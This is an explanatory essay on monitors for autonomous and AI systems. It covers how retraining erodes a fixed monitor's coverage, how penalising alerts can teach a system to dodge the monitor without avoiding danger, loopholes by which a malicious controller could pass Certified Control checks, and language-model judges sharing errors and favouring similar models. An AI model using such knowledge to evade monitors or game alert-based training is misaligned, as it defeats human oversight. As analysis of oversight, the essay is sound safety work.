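Some developers write principles instead of a fixed list. For its Constitutional Classifiers (2025), Anthropic wrote a document describing permitted and forbidden content, had language models generate examples from it, and trained the guardrail on those examples. If the document omits a danger, developers can quickly add it and generate new examples, but until somebody notices the omission, the training data will contain few examples of that danger. A main model trained from the same document would have the same gap.

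A language model depends on its categories less strictly than Uber's software did, where fixed rules linked each class to a predicted path. The model can generalise beyond its categories, so a guardrail might flag the deleted backups because they resemble sabotage. But the developer has no particular reason to expect this, and a test set built from the same 14 categories won't show whether it happens.

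### Why some definitions have to be shared

The monitor and the system should still share some definitions. If the driving software measures the distance to the centre of a ten-metre lorry and the monitor measures it to the rear bumper, their measurements will differ by five metres every time, even though both are correct. Engineers who see thousands of such disagreements will soon stop investigating them. Even when both measure distance the same way, someone has to decide what counts as an error. Buerkle and colleagues counted low branches as false alarms, but concede that a car might do better to avoid them.

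Writing shared assumptions down can also reveal gaps. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) proposes a method for recording the assumptions behind each rule of a car's behaviour. In its evaluation, on two example scenarios under German law, this made gaps easier to identify and address. Two scenarios are little evidence, and people can't record an assumption they don't know they are making. But the method could have helped at Uber. If a document had stated that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks, any operator who had seen one cross elsewhere could have objected.

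Volvo's City Safety braking system was inactive in the Tempe crash partly because Volvo and Uber had no shared rule for conflicting brake commands. A monitor has to share some conventions with the system it checks, such as units, coordinates and the priority of commands, but it doesn't have to share the list of dangers. Two teams can compile separate lists from different evidence, such as crash records for one and operators' reports for the other, and compare them before building anything. The teams can then decide together what to do about any danger that appears on only one list.

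## How retraining the system changes what its monitor catches

A monitor with its own sensors, code and list of dangers can lose coverage when developers retrain the system it watches, even if the monitor itself is unchanged. Coverage is an average over the failures that this particular system produces, so it changes if retraining changes the mix of failures.

Suppose a self-driving car makes two types of dangerous mistake. Some are easy for the monitor to catch, such as driving towards a parked car in plain view, and it prevents 90% of the resulting crashes. Others are hard, such as driving too fast past a van that hides a pedestrian, and it prevents only 20%. In a million kilometres, the driving software makes 80 easy mistakes and 20 hard ones. The monitor prevents 72 + 4 = 76 of the 100 crashes, so its coverage is 76%. The table compares this with two possible results of retraining:

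| | Easy mistakes | Hard mistakes | Coverage | Crashes despite the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 80 | 20 | 76% | 24 |
| Easy mistakes fall, hard ones stay | 20 | 20 | 55% | 18 |
| Easy mistakes fall, hard ones rise | 10 | 30 | 38% | 25 |

If retraining makes only the easy mistakes rarer, the car is safer, with 18 crashes instead of 24. But an engineer who assumed that the monitor still caught 76% of mistakes would expect fewer than 10 crashes.

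If the hard mistakes also become more common, the car can become more dangerous. The software now makes 40 mistakes instead of 100, but crashes rise from 24 to 25 because 10 extra hard mistakes cause 8 crashes and removing 70 easy ones prevents only 7. This can't happen if no type of mistake becomes more common.

Retraining can also raise coverage, if it mainly removes mistakes that are hard for the monitor to catch. Coverage therefore depends on both the system and the monitor. In terms of difficulty functions, retraining changes which inputs are hard for the system, and so how much they overlap with the inputs that are hard for the monitor.

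### Five stages of one driving network

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested whether this happens in a simulated car. A single neural network did all the driving, from perception to motion control. It learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and they saved it at five stages of training. The monitor contained no machine learning and used a LiDAR, which the driving network did not. It compared two consecutive scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching an object, and braked if the car was getting too close to stop in time.

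The 2,400 test scenarios combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The default traffic was 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other levels doubled one or both. Each version of the network drove every scenario without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed the same trip with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash, because an earlier false alarm might have slowed the car and prevented the crash they wanted to study. This also meant the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them.

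The first three columns of results are for default traffic. The last is an average over all four traffic levels, calculated from the published rates.

| Training stage | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor | Crashes per km with monitor, all traffic levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 | 0.256 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 | 0.154 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 | 0.217 |
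| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 | 0.206 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 | 0.174 |

Between stages 2 and 5, the network became much safer on its own, but the car with the monitor became less safe. Averaged over traffic levels, the monitored car's crash rate rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per km. If the monitor's coverage had not changed, the rate would have fallen to 0.107, so anyone relying on the old coverage figure would have underestimated the actual rate by 39%.

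The rise at default traffic is only 4%, which could be chance, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. But the rate rose at all four traffic levels, by as much as 18%. On average, the crashes the monitor prevented fell from about 0.45 to 0.24 per km, while those it failed to prevent became more common. Terrosi and colleagues say that training removes hazards the monitor could handle and adds some it can't. They did not sort the crashes by type, so it isn't clear what made the remaining ones harder to prevent.

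The monitor's coverage fell between stages 2 and 3 even though the driving got worse, so an engineer can't correct an old coverage figure by subtracting a fixed amount for each improvement in the driving.

Terrosi and colleagues say their experiment proves that the effect exists, but doesn't show whether it is common or rare in real vehicles. Their car was immature, and even at stage 5 it crashed about once every 3.4 km without the monitor.

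### A robot arm and a low camera

A later paper, *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), identified which failures remained after a simulated robot arm was trained to put a cube in a tray. A vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, judged from a picture of the final scene whether the arm had succeeded. This judge can miss failures just as a safety monitor can, although it only checks the result and doesn't stop the arm.

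One common failure was a "hover", in which the arm was still holding the cube above the floor of the tray. The camera was low and in front, so it showed the gap under the cube only if the cube was above the rim. In a separate test, the judge wrongly accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it.

The arm learned only from attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes, so the judge had no influence on training. Averaged over 20 runs, the success rate was 97.0%, compared with 66.8% without training. But the judge accepted 50.0% of the remaining hovers, compared with 31.1% without training. The counts below pool all the runs, with 10,000 attempts in each column:

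| | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Hovers at or above the rim | 1,093 | 84 |
| Of these, accepted by the judge | 66 (6%) | 4 (5%) |
| Hovers below the rim | 499 | 91 |
| Of these, accepted by the judge | 431 (86%) | 82 (90%) |

The judge was about as reliable as before on each kind of hover, but its overall miss rate rose because training removed 92% of the visible hovers and only 82% of the hidden ones. Undetected hovers still fell from 5.0% of attempts to 0.9%, though they would have fallen to about 0.5% if the miss rate had not changed.

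Training on successes doesn't explain the whole change. When Guan and colleagues fitted the arm's settings to all attempts, including failures, the judge's miss rate for hovers still rose to 41.4%. The arm followed a script with a few adjustable settings, and it used the same height setting whether or not it released the cube. Learning to place the cube lower could therefore lower the hovers too. A neural network might not link the two heights in this way. The result also covers only one judge, one task and one camera position.

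### Language models and fixed guardrails

Studies of language models have tested parts of this effect, though none of those described here measured a guardrail's coverage before and after retraining. A guardrail that checks requests adds protection only on the harmful ones that the model would answer. Karne (2026) measured this in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, using 647 harmful requests, each written in three versions from indirect to blunt. On the middle version, the guardrail Llama Guard 3 flagged 77% of all requests, but only 35% of the 71 that the model Gemma 4 31B answered at least once in eight tries. On the indirect version, all seven monitors in the main test caught refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones.

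Karne compared requests, not versions of a model. But the result suggests that if more safety training teaches a model to refuse more of the blunt requests, the guardrail could catch a smaller share of the requests the model still answers, even though the guardrail's benchmark score stays the same.

Changing the model can also affect how stable a guardrail's verdicts are. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) examined how often guardrails changed their verdict on an answer when the context included retrieved documents. Of the eight models that wrote answers, Gemma 7B had the lowest rate of changed verdicts with Llama Guard 4 but the highest with another guardrail, gpt-oss-20B.

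Retraining also changes a probe's input, even when the prompt is the same, because a probe reads the model's internal activations. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models and kept them fixed while updating the models in up to twelve ways. Duan measured the probes' performance by AUC, the chance that a prompt the probe should flag gets a higher score than one it shouldn't. After fine-tuning (further training on new examples), AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. After quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely, it fell that much in about 2% of cases.

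The updated activations usually still contained the information the probes needed. New probes trained on them recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC in the cases checked. Duan also repaired old probes without new labels, by running the same prompts through both versions of the model and fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones. This recovered at least half the lost AUC, the threshold for success, in all 111 cases that needed repair.

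A probe's detection and false alarm rates can change a lot while its AUC stays steady, because a deployed probe flags every prompt that scores above a fixed threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept them fixed across 16 public model updates. In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. When Mistral 7B Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts detected fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. In several other updates, detection rose, often along with false alarms. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false alarm rate back to about 1% in all nine comparisons in the first phase of the study.

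These probe studies used fixed sets of prompts and did not check which ones the updated model would answer. They show that an update can change a probe's recall, but coverage could change by more or less than recall does.

### Multiplying by an old coverage figure

Multiplying the system's failure rate by 1 minus the monitor's coverage gives the correct crash rate only if both figures come from the same version of the system under the same conditions. Engineers often want to use this calculation because it saves testing, as multiplying the failure rates of two channels does, and seems to let them update the system without retesting the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues call this solution "illusory". Each update calls for a new test of the system and monitor together. As with Weast's two channels, only failures count as trials in that test, so it takes longer as the system improves.

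Engineers could measure coverage separately for each type of failure and update the average whenever the mix of failures changed. This would give the right answer in the example of easy and hard mistakes, but it requires them to choose the right types. Guan and colleagues' original test set for this judge, task and camera contained only hovers above the rim, and the judge accepted none of them. In a later training experiment, hovers made up 81% of the failures that the judge accepted. A calculation that treated "hover" as one type would have predicted no missed hovers.

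Without a new coverage figure, an engineer can still use the failure rate of the system alone as an upper limit on the rate with the monitor, provided the monitor doesn't cause crashes itself. This limit is conservative because it ignores the crashes the monitor prevents. For the stage 5 network in Terrosi and colleagues' experiment, it averages 0.42 crashes per km, about 2.4 times the actual rate with the monitor.

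### Training on the monitor's alerts

A monitor's alerts are an attractive training signal because they are automatic and often indicate a real danger. Terrosi and colleagues did not train the system on them, and leave open whether doing so would further reduce the monitor's coverage.

Retraining the system to avoid alerts would probably reduce the share of its mistakes that the monitor catches. In the earlier example, suppose the software receives a penalty for every alert. Easy mistakes trigger an alert 90% of the time and hard ones 20%, so the penalty mostly discourages easy mistakes. If retraining removes 90% of the easy mistakes and 20% of the hard ones, 8 easy and 16 hard mistakes remain. Crashes fall from 24 to about 14, but the monitor now catches 43% of mistakes, down from 76%.

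The software might instead learn to avoid the alert without avoiding the danger, for example by approaching obstacles from an angle that the monitor covers poorly. Suppose 20 of the easy mistakes turn into hard ones and the other 60 disappear. The monitor now catches 8 mistakes instead of 76, so the developers see almost 90% fewer alerts, but crashes rise from 24 to 32.

Guan and colleagues tested something similar by using the judge's verdicts to select which attempts the arm learned from. In seven settings, they had already identified the types of failure that the judge tended to miss. Training on its verdicts still reduced those failures in six of the seven, by 2.2 to 14.6 percentage points, but usually by less than training on the true results did. In the remaining setting, those failures rose by 7.8 points.

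Consistent errors clearly did more harm than the same number of random ones in four of the eight settings Guan and colleagues tried, and the difference was uncertain in the rest. To make the errors random without changing their number, they shuffled the judge's approvals among the successful attempts, and separately among the failed ones, before training. In the worst setting, the judge often accepted attempts that left the cube on the table behind the tray. After training on its actual verdicts, 15.4% of attempts ended that way, compared with 1.2% after training on the shuffled ones.

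In an earlier run of that worst setting, approval from a second camera position raised the final success rate from 75.6% to 94.0%. Developers of a car or an AI agent could similarly train on one monitor's alerts and keep a different monitor for use after release. But if both monitors miss the same mistakes, training will leave those mistakes in place, and the second monitor's coverage will fall too.

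## Checks that stay sound although they share the system's data

Most of the monitors described so far inherited mistakes from the system they monitored because they took its conclusions, such as a list of obstacles, as correct input. A monitor can instead require evidence for a conclusion and check that evidence. If the check is sound, meaning that bad evidence never passes, the system's mistakes can cause a needless stop but not an accident. This can hold even when all of the monitor's data comes through the system.

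### Finding and checking

The approach works because checking an answer is often far easier than finding one, as in Sha's sorting example. A solver is a program that searches for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions, and anyone can test a solution it finds. But if it reports that no solution exists, for example that an attacker has no way into a network, there is nothing to inspect, as Philipp (2026) points out in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*. The remedy is a certificate, which records the solver's reasoning in steps so small that a simple program can check each one.

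Philipp gives an example with four conditions on two statements, x and y:

1. x is true or y is true.
2. x is true or y is false.
3. x is false or y is true.
4. x is false or y is false.

A certificate that these four conditions have no solution needs two more lines. Line 5 reads "x is true" and cites conditions 1 and 2, because if x were false, condition 1 would make y true and condition 2 would make y false. Line 6 is a contradiction and cites conditions 3 and 4 and line 5, because if x is true, condition 3 makes y true and condition 4 makes y false. The checker only compares each line with the ones it cites and never searches for a proof, so it can be small enough for engineers to prove it correct. The solver can be large and have many bugs, because the checker will reject any wrong step.

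Philipp had AI agents write such checkers and prove them correct. The project found defects in three existing proof checkers and in five solvers, four of which wrongly reported that problems had no solution. The code around a checker can also cause errors. *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (2026) describes a connecting program that searched a checker's output for the word "VERIFIED". The checker printed "NOT VERIFIED" when a proof failed, so the program counted every proof as a success.

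### Why a conventional monitor falls short

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) apply the idea to self-driving cars in *Certified Control*. They want a monitor to be verifiable (simple enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing), tolerant (intervening only when necessary) and sensitive (preventing accidents in a wide range of typical conditions). They argue that a conventional monitor can have only two of these properties, because being both tolerant and sensitive takes sophisticated perception, which engineers can't verify.

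Their example is a LiDAR in falling snow. A simple monitor might brake when more than 10% of the laser points are closer than the car's stopping distance. It would ignore a motorcycle that accounts for only 8% of the points. With a much lower threshold, it would catch the motorcycle but also brake for snowflakes. A program that tells snowflakes from motorcycles would solve both problems, but engineers would then have to verify that program.

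Existing monitors fit this pattern. Automatic emergency braking is simple but often brakes too late, and RSS gets positions and speeds from unverified perception software. Still, the argument is a judgement about current techniques rather than a proven result. Bansal and colleagues later built a LiDAR detector with provable limits, though it caused some extra braking.

### How Certified Control works

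In Certified Control, the driving software has to justify each action to the monitor:

1. The LiDAR signs each point it measures with a cryptographic key that the driving software doesn't have.
2. The driving software interprets the scene by any method it likes, including neural networks, and decides to drive on.
3. It selects LiDAR points that show the path is clear, leaves out those it considers snow, and sends the rest to the monitor in horizontal rows. These points and the proposed action form the certificate.
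4. The monitor checks the signatures and then three properties. No point may be closer than the stopping distance. The points must extend across the full width and height of the path. The gaps between neighbouring points must be small.
5. If everything passes, the car drives on. If not, the monitor intervenes.

A LiDAR point is evidence of an object and of empty space in front of it, because the laser beam could reach the point only if nothing stood in the way. If neighbouring points in a row are at most 10 centimetres apart, any obstacle within the stopping distance that is wider than that and tall enough to span a row must have blocked at least one beam and produced a point that is too close. If the driving software includes that point in the certificate, the certificate fails the distance check. If the software leaves it out, the gap between the remaining points is too wide and the certificate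 fails the density check. The software can't move the point further away, because the signature would no longer match. Choosing which points to include can therefore make a clear path fail the checks, but it can't make a path blocked by such an obstacle pass.

This should hold even against the malicious doer that Koopman, Kane and Black imagine, but only if the designers close two loopholes. Each signature must cover the time of measurement, or the driving software could reuse points from before a pedestrian stepped out. The monitor must also set its own limits. In the published code, the certificate supplies the stopping distance, the lane edges and the largest permitted gap, so a faulty or malicious controller could pass the check by permitting gaps of ten metres.

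### The proof and the tests

To verify the monitor, Jackson and colleagues first proved by hand that its code carries out the specified checks. They then argued that if a certificate passes these checks, it rules out obstacles above a certain size. Their argument uses the lemma that if neighboring points on a line are at most δ apart and the points reach both ends, any segment longer than δ contains at least one of them. They proved the lemma by hand and also confirmed it with the solver Z3 for 3 to 99 points.

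The second stage contains a small mistake. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the monitor detects any wide enough obstacle taller than the spacing between rows plus the amount by which a point may deviate from its row. But the points in one row may all be too high while those in the row below are all too low, so the deviation counts twice. If rows are 20 centimetres apart and points may deviate by 5 centimetres, the stated limit is 25 centimetres, but the gap can be 30, and an obstacle 28 centimetres tall could fit into it. The limit is easy to correct. Z3 did not reveal the mistake because it checked only the lemma about a single line.

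Jackson and colleagues tested the design on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The driving software removed the confetti from its certificate, and the monitor let the car continue. When the researchers altered the software to remove the branches too, this left a gap in the points, and the monitor rejected the certificate. They report no error rates, so the tests show that the design can work but not how often it fails.

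The monitor had 32 lines of code and the controller had 2,162. The difference is less impressive because 2,064 of the controller's lines belong to two general-purpose libraries. But the controller used no machine learning, and the perception software in a real car is far larger. The model car's LiDAR didn't sign its points. Jackson and colleagues only measured how long signing would take, and found that a method based on a shared secret could sign and verify 100 points in 1.4 milliseconds.

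### What engineers still have to trust

Certified Control removes the perception and planning software from the trusted base. The trusted base still includes the monitor, the LiDAR, the brakes, the low-level control software, and the safety case, which is the argument that an approved action is safe.

A faulty LiDAR can therefore still defeat the monitor. If it overstates every distance by 20 metres, it will sign the wrong distances and the monitor will accept them. Timestamps help with some faults. In a camera version of the system, the monitor rejected any image more than 0.8 seconds old, which would catch a frozen image that kept its original timestamp. Jackson and colleagues suggest giving the monitor its own sensor and using the certificate to determine where it looks. The monitor would then not rely on the shared sensor or have to interpret a whole scene, but they did not build this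 version.

The safety case also states that an accepted certificate does not rule out every hazard. A tall, thin pole may fit between the points and go undetected. Like the Buerkle monitor, this one can fail to detect a missing section of bridge, because points on the far side can pass every check.

The monitor still depends on the driving software to avoid false alarms. If a bug prevents the software from assembling a good certificate, the car stops on a clear road, and Jackson and colleagues concede that this is a problem where stopping is itself risky. Open country could also cause false alarms, because some beams may hit nothing. A missing reflection doesn't prove that the space is free, since a very dark surface may not return one either.

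### Why camera evidence is harder

Unlike a LiDAR point, which measures a distance, a pixel records only colour and brightness. Jackson and colleagues tried a certificate for lane markings that contained a camera image and two proposed lane lines. The monitor checked that the lines were parallel, were the right distance apart, and followed bright edges in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driving system, the monitor caught several wrong lane lines, but it also rejected frames in which the paint had faded or other cars hid the markings.

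A false lane line can pass both checks. Sunlight reflected along a concrete barrier may look like a lane marking, and Jackson and colleagues connect this with Tesla cars that swerved towards barriers. They therefore added LiDAR points to the certificate to show that each line lay on the ground. In a test with one strip of tape on a raised platform, the two lines looked correct to the camera, but the monitor rejected them. However, the controller calculated the ground's position without giving evidence for it, so that calculation stayed in the trusted base.

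Railway signals have standard shapes, which makes them easier to check. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) uses a neural network to find signals in an image and a simple program to check each one for two similar shapes at the expected angle. Three versions of the network were tested on 28,283 generated images. They produced between 3,545 and 5,944 false detections without the checker and at most three with it. The share of signals correctly detected fell from 52–61% to 47–52%. The checker can't recover signals that the network misses, because it only checks those the network has found.

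Adding this kind of checker can make a train less safe. Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, simulated a train that had a map of the signals and stopped if it detected no signal where it expected one. Without the checker, 82.8% of 500 runs were safe. With it, there were no false detections, but only 63.0% of runs were safe. One cause was that the checker sometimes rejected a correctly detected stop signal, and the train could then drive on if it had already detected a signal to proceed at the same place. In the LiDAR design, a rejected certificate stops the car, but here a rejection could remove the reason to stop. When Gruteser and colleagues exempted stop signals from the check, 80.4% of runs were safe.

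### A monitor that may be perfect

A simple, verified monitor also makes the risk easier to calculate. Littlewood and Rushby prove that engineers can multiply the system's failure rate by the probability that the monitor is imperfect, meaning that it would eventually fail if it ran long enough. Multiplying the failure rates of the system and the monitor is wrong when their failures are correlated.

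Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. It was required to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is much simpler and needs no software, so it might have no design faults.

Let pA be the probability that the main system fails on a randomly chosen occasion, and pB the probability that the monitor is imperfect. There are two cases:

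- If the monitor is perfect, the two never fail together.
- If the monitor is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it misses every failure of the main system.

A coincident failure therefore requires the main system to fail and the monitor to be imperfect:

P(both fail) ≤ P(system fails and monitor is imperfect) = pA·pB

The last step treats the system failing on a given occasion and the monitor being imperfect as independent events. This is reasonable because whether the monitor is perfect doesn't change from one occasion to the next. An engineer who knows pA can't better predict whether the system will fail on the next occasion by learning that the monitor has a flaw somewhere. Learning that the monitor failed on that same occasion would help, because it suggests that the occasion is a hard one.

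If the system fails on a demand with probability pA = 0.001, and the monitor has probability pB = 0.01 of being imperfect, the probability that both fail on the same demand is at most 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000. This limit holds even if their failures are correlated. Suppose the same process builds 100 monitors, of which 99 are perfect, and each watches a system that fails on 100 of 100,000 demands. The perfect monitors catch every failure. The imperfect one misses at most 100, even if it fails on exactly the same demands as its system. Across all 10 million demands, there are therefore at most 100 coincident failures, or one in 100,000.

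The result is an average over monitors that engineers might have built. For any actual monitor, the risk is either zero or as high as one in 1,000. If a manufacturer installs the same monitor in a million cars, they all share that monitor's risk, so it doesn't average out across the cars.

### Doubts that affect both parts

Nobody knows pA or pB exactly, and an assessor's estimates of them may be linked. If the main system fails in testing because its engineers misunderstood a requirement, the assessor has reason to doubt the monitor too.

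Suppose the assessor thinks there is an even chance that the engineers understood the problem well. If they did, pA is 0.0001 and pB is 0.001. If they did not, pA is 0.0019 and pB is 0.019. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the product is 0.000018, almost twice the product of the averages.

Littlewood and Rushby propose handling this with a separate allowance, C, for the probability of a flaw that affects both parts. They assume that such a flaw makes both certain to fail, so the limit becomes

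C + (1 − C)·pA·pB

If C is 0.00001, the total in the earlier example is about 0.00002. Making both parts much better then barely helps. If pA and pB were each 0.0001, their product would be only one in 100 million, but C would keep the total at about one in 100,000.

If a monitor shares sensors with the system it watches, the bound on their combined failure rate also includes the rate of failures that come from the shared parts. Suppose a car's driving software fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and 2% of those failures come from a LiDAR that the monitor also uses. The LiDAR then contributes 0.00002 failures per hour, which even a perfect monitor could not reduce. If the monitor has a 1% chance of being imperfect, all the other failures add at most 0.00001 per hour.

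### Monitors that are almost perfect

Testing can't distinguish a perfect monitor from one that fails once in a trillion demands. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure rate no higher than a very small number ε. If pB is now the probability that the monitor is not quasi-perfect, then

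P(both fail) ≤ ε·(1 − pB) + pA·pB

The new term covers the case where the monitor is quasi-perfect. The monitor then fails at a rate of at most ε, and the two parts can't fail together more often than that, so this term also needs no assumption about correlation.

The limit depends heavily on ε. Zhao and colleagues consider a reactor protection system that faces two demands a year for 50 years. For a 99% chance of no failures in those 100 demands, ε has to be about 0.0001. With pA at 0.001 and pB at 0.01, the limit is 0.00011, about ten times higher than for a possibly perfect monitor. With ε at one in 10 million, the difference almost disappears.

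The advantage of quasi-perfection is that long testing can provide strong evidence for it. In one of Zhao and colleagues' illustrative calculations, ε was one in a million. Increasing the number of failure-free tests from 100,000 to 10 million left the upper limit on the probability that the monitor was imperfect at 2.8%, but lowered the limit on the probability that it was not quasi-perfect from 2.5% to about one in a million.

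They also show how to avoid estimating the link between an assessor's beliefs. Suppose ε is one in 10 million, and the assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 0.00001 and 95% confident that pB is below 0.01. Adding the two 5% doubts leaves at least 90% confidence that the pair fails less than about once in 5 million demands, however the beliefs are linked. Without further information, however, Zhao and colleagues can show only that the average risk is at most about 5%, because the assessor has not ruled out that both parts are very unreliable. If the assessor is also certain that pA is below 0.001 and pB is below 0.1, the limit drops to about 0.000005.

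### A perfect check of the wrong thing

None of these calculations helps if the monitor checks the wrong property. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, so it triggered a reset when the aircraft did roll that fast. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor met its requirements.

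Littlewood and Rushby also describe an Airbus A340 on which two engines ran out of fuel in February 2005, although there was plenty in other tanks. A separate computer monitored the fuel levels and could raise an alarm, but the warning system ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of those computers still counted as healthy, although it could no longer send commands to the pumps. This mistaken rule for judging a computer healthy affected both the fuel system and the warning. Littlewood and Rushby would rather have monitored how fuel was distributed among the tanks, which could have revealed the problem much earlier.

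Formal proof doesn't remove this risk. Philipp's system prevents the AI agents from changing a specification after review, but Philipp acknowledges that the reviewers may approve a wrong one. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) similarly warns that checking a step does not supply a legitimate specification or show that its assumptions about the environment are true. Like the minimum height in Bansal and colleagues' detector, the minimum obstacle size in Certified Control is such a specification. If engineers set it too high, even a perfect monitor can let the car hit something smaller.

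### Why learned monitors rarely qualify

A monitor that has failed even once is not perfect. The detectors tested by Cao and colleagues and the guardrails tested by Karne all missed some dangers, so pB is 1 for them, and Littlewood and Rushby's formula shows no benefit from adding them. Developers can retrain a network to fix a failure, but that produces a new network, and passing the old tests is weak evidence that it has no other faults.

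Strong evidence for perfection usually comes from a precise specification, a simple design and a proof. Assurance for critical components traditionally requires a near-complete understanding of how they behave. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby report that people consider such an understanding infeasible for machine learning. Their *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) describes the same difficulty with any world model that a learned perception system builds.

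Developers can get statistical guarantees instead. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) aims for a high probability that a component's error rate is below a chosen limit. It considers an absolute guarantee infeasible in practice because the environment is uncertain. A statistical guarantee resembles quasi-perfection, but the error rates are usually far too high to qualify. If a learned monitor misses 1% of dangers, ε is 0.01, which is ten times the failure rate of a system that fails once in 1,000 occasions. Showing that ε is below one in 10 million would take about 46 million representative tests without a failure.

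A learned component can still find the evidence, as the driving software does in Certified Control, if a simpler program checks that evidence. Similarly, a claim of possible perfection might be justified for a fixed rule that checks an AI agent's plan, but not for a language model that judges the same plan.

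## How far language models share the errors of the models they check

Developers often have to use a language model as the checker because no fixed rule can decide whether an essay is accurate or a plan is harmful. They usually choose one with different weights (the numbers a network learns in training), often from another company.

Two such models still have a lot in common. Both learned mostly from public text, much of it the same, so both may have been trained on thousands of repetitions of the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains. Their developers then trained them in similar ways, on examples of good answers and on ratings of the models' own answers. Some developers also train their models on text that another company's model wrote. Some questions would also mislead almost any model, however it was trained.

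### Choosing the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistake on multiple-choice questions. They used two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. On the 71-model leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, averaged across pairs, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the 349-model leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

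A checker that answers each question itself and compares the results misses an error only if it makes the same one. Suppose the checker also answers incorrectly on half of the questions that the monitored model gets wrong. If the two choose the same wrong option in 60% of those shared failures, the checker accepts 30% of the model's wrong answers, so its coverage (the share of errors it catches) is 70%. If they chose at random among three wrong options, coverage would be 83%.

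More accurate models shared more errors. On the 71-model leaderboard, when both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the share of their joint errors on which they chose the same wrong option was about 13.5 percentage points higher. Coming from the same company added only about 2 points. On the larger leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, a shared company nearly 7 and a shared architecture nearly 8. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, so a developer would have gained almost nothing by using one to check the other. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

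Random choice is a low baseline for agreement between models, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the rise in shared errors with accuracy, since two accurate models would both give the right answer and be marked wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure called CAPA that corrects for accuracy:

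CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models are each right on 90% of questions with four options. If they were independent, both would be right on 81% and both would choose the same wrong option on about 0.3%, so they would agree on 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, CAPA is about 0.46. Zero means that they agree no more than independent models would. (The full measure uses the probabilities that the models give each option, not just their final choices.)

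Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that the more capable ones had higher CAPA scores, even though they compared only models from different developers. In a preliminary look at the causes, they found that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty probably isn't the main reason. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that later stages of training may contribute.

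Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. These judges gave higher grades to models that were more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and grade. Accuracy explains part of this, because the more accurate models were also more similar to the judges. But after controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B graded 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

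Both studies mostly tested models from 2024 or earlier, such as Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o mini, which are much less capable than today's. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and still found substantial correlation. On a mixture of fairly easy benchmarks, the average ρ was 0.53 for pairs of models from the same company and 0.46 for pairs from different companies. On a harder benchmark, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

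### A checker from another family

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined how much a lower correlation helps someone who uses one model to check another. They tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J families. The models ranged from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Each model judged claims from five datasets, which covered simple facts, common misconceptions, questions about a passage, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether film reviews are positive.

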